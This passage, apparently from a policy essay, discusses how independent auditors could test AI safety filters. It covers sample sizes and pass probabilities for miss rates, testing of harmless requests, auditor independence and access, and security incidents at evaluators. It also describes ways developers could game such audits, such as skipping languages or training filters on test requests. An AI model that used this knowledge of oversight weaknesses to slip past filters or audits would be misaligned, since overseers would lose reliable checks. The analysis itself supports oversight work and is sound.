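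For a pass to mean something, the auditor has to fix the limit and the size of the test in advance. Suppose the limit is a miss rate of 5%, and the auditor sends 500 harmful requests. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below the limit, the auditor can accept at most 16 misses. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance that the filter passes is

*P*(pass) = Σ C(500, *i*) × *m*^*i* × (1 − *m*)^(500 − *i*), for *i* from 0 to 16

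where C(500, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* requests from 500.

| True miss rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 2% | about 97% |
| 3% | about 67% |
| 4% | about 22% |
| 5% | about 4% |

A filter with a true miss rate of 3%, well within the limit, would still fail the test a third of the time. With 2,000 requests it would pass more than 99% of the time, so developers with good filters should want large tests. The auditor also has to publish failed attempts, because a filter exactly at the limit has about a 4% chance of passing a single test but about a 30% chance of passing at least one of ten tests with fresh requests.

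A range gives readers more information than a pass, but it can hide large changes. If a filter's miss rate rises from 1.1% to 4.9%, it lets through more than four times as many harmful requests, but its published range stays at 1–5%. The auditor could also publish whether the rate on the same test has risen or fallen since the last version, and by roughly what factor.

The auditor would also need to test harmless requests, or a developer could pass by making the filter block almost everything. An evaluator with special access can publish both rates, as SecureBio did for GPT-5.6 Sol while keeping control of its own methods. However, SecureBio did not check OpenAI's recall figures for the monitors.

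The researcher Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is premature to talk of auditing AI companies, because they don't make structured claims that anyone could cleanly verify. Cotra adds that safety standards cannot develop while the public has to rely on opaque judgment. This argument concerns the risk that humans lose control of AI, which has no settled measurements. Filters are easier to audit, because an auditor can verify a claim that a filter misses at most 5% of a given set of requests at a given threshold. But the objection does apply to CAISI's verdict on Fable 5, which nobody outside could verify or refute, and to the auditor's choice of requests. If the whole test stays secret, other experts can't argue that it was too easy, so the auditor would need to describe how it wrote the requests and release old ones after replacing them.

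METR has proposed that developers share sensitive information about risks with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries, according to a summary on PulseAugur, a news aggregator. But METR acknowledges that a duty to disclose risks can discourage developers from looking for them. For example, a developer that must publish every miss rate it measures could avoid a bad number by not testing its filter in Slovak. An independent test could help prevent this if the auditor chose what to test.

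### Payment, access and staffing

A company that pays for its own audit can choose a lenient auditor. The Digital Services Act limits this with its rules on fees and consulting, and the many negative audit opinions suggest that auditors are willing to criticise paying clients. No comparable law protects AI evaluators. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. METR notes on its website that AI companies have given it access to their models and credit for running them. Both depend on developers' goodwill for future access, even if developers don't pay them.

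The developer also decides which auditors get access and what they see. OpenAI approves the individual Transluce employees and decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which at least makes a refusal embarrassing. Transluce can also take disagreements to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the committee will receive the unredacted report. But the committee is part of the foundation that oversees OpenAI, so the public still depends on the organisation under review.

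The sharpest criticism of the Anthropic arrangement comes from Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges replies that METR has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, too few staff, and social ties that would probably disqualify an accountant from auditing the company. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Unlike a bank supervisor, METR cannot order changes and can only publish. Publishing can be effective, as METR showed when it corrected the impression left by Anthropic's public report, but only if people outside the company respond.

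Small audit teams will also struggle to keep up with changes to the classifiers. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce has six weeks. Anthropic changed Fable 5's classifiers several times between June and September 2026. A passing result from June would have been out of date by July, when the model returned with a retrained cybersecurity classifier. Automated tests that run on every new version would solve much of this problem, as long as the developer could not train the filter on the test requests.

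Every evaluator that holds sensitive data is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed in *Update on Security at METR* that in March attackers stole a key for using public models, and that in May attackers tried to reach internal data through a part of its system that METR had accidentally exposed. The May attempt failed, and METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either case, but it treated both as near misses. An auditor could reduce the risk by working on the developer's computers and taking away only the totals.

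If an auditor certified only an average error rate, many users would still lack the figure they need, even if the auditor were competent and independent. A virologist could trust a certificate for all of biology and still find the product unusable. The auditor would already have the separate rate for virology, and attackers would gain almost nothing from seeing it published.
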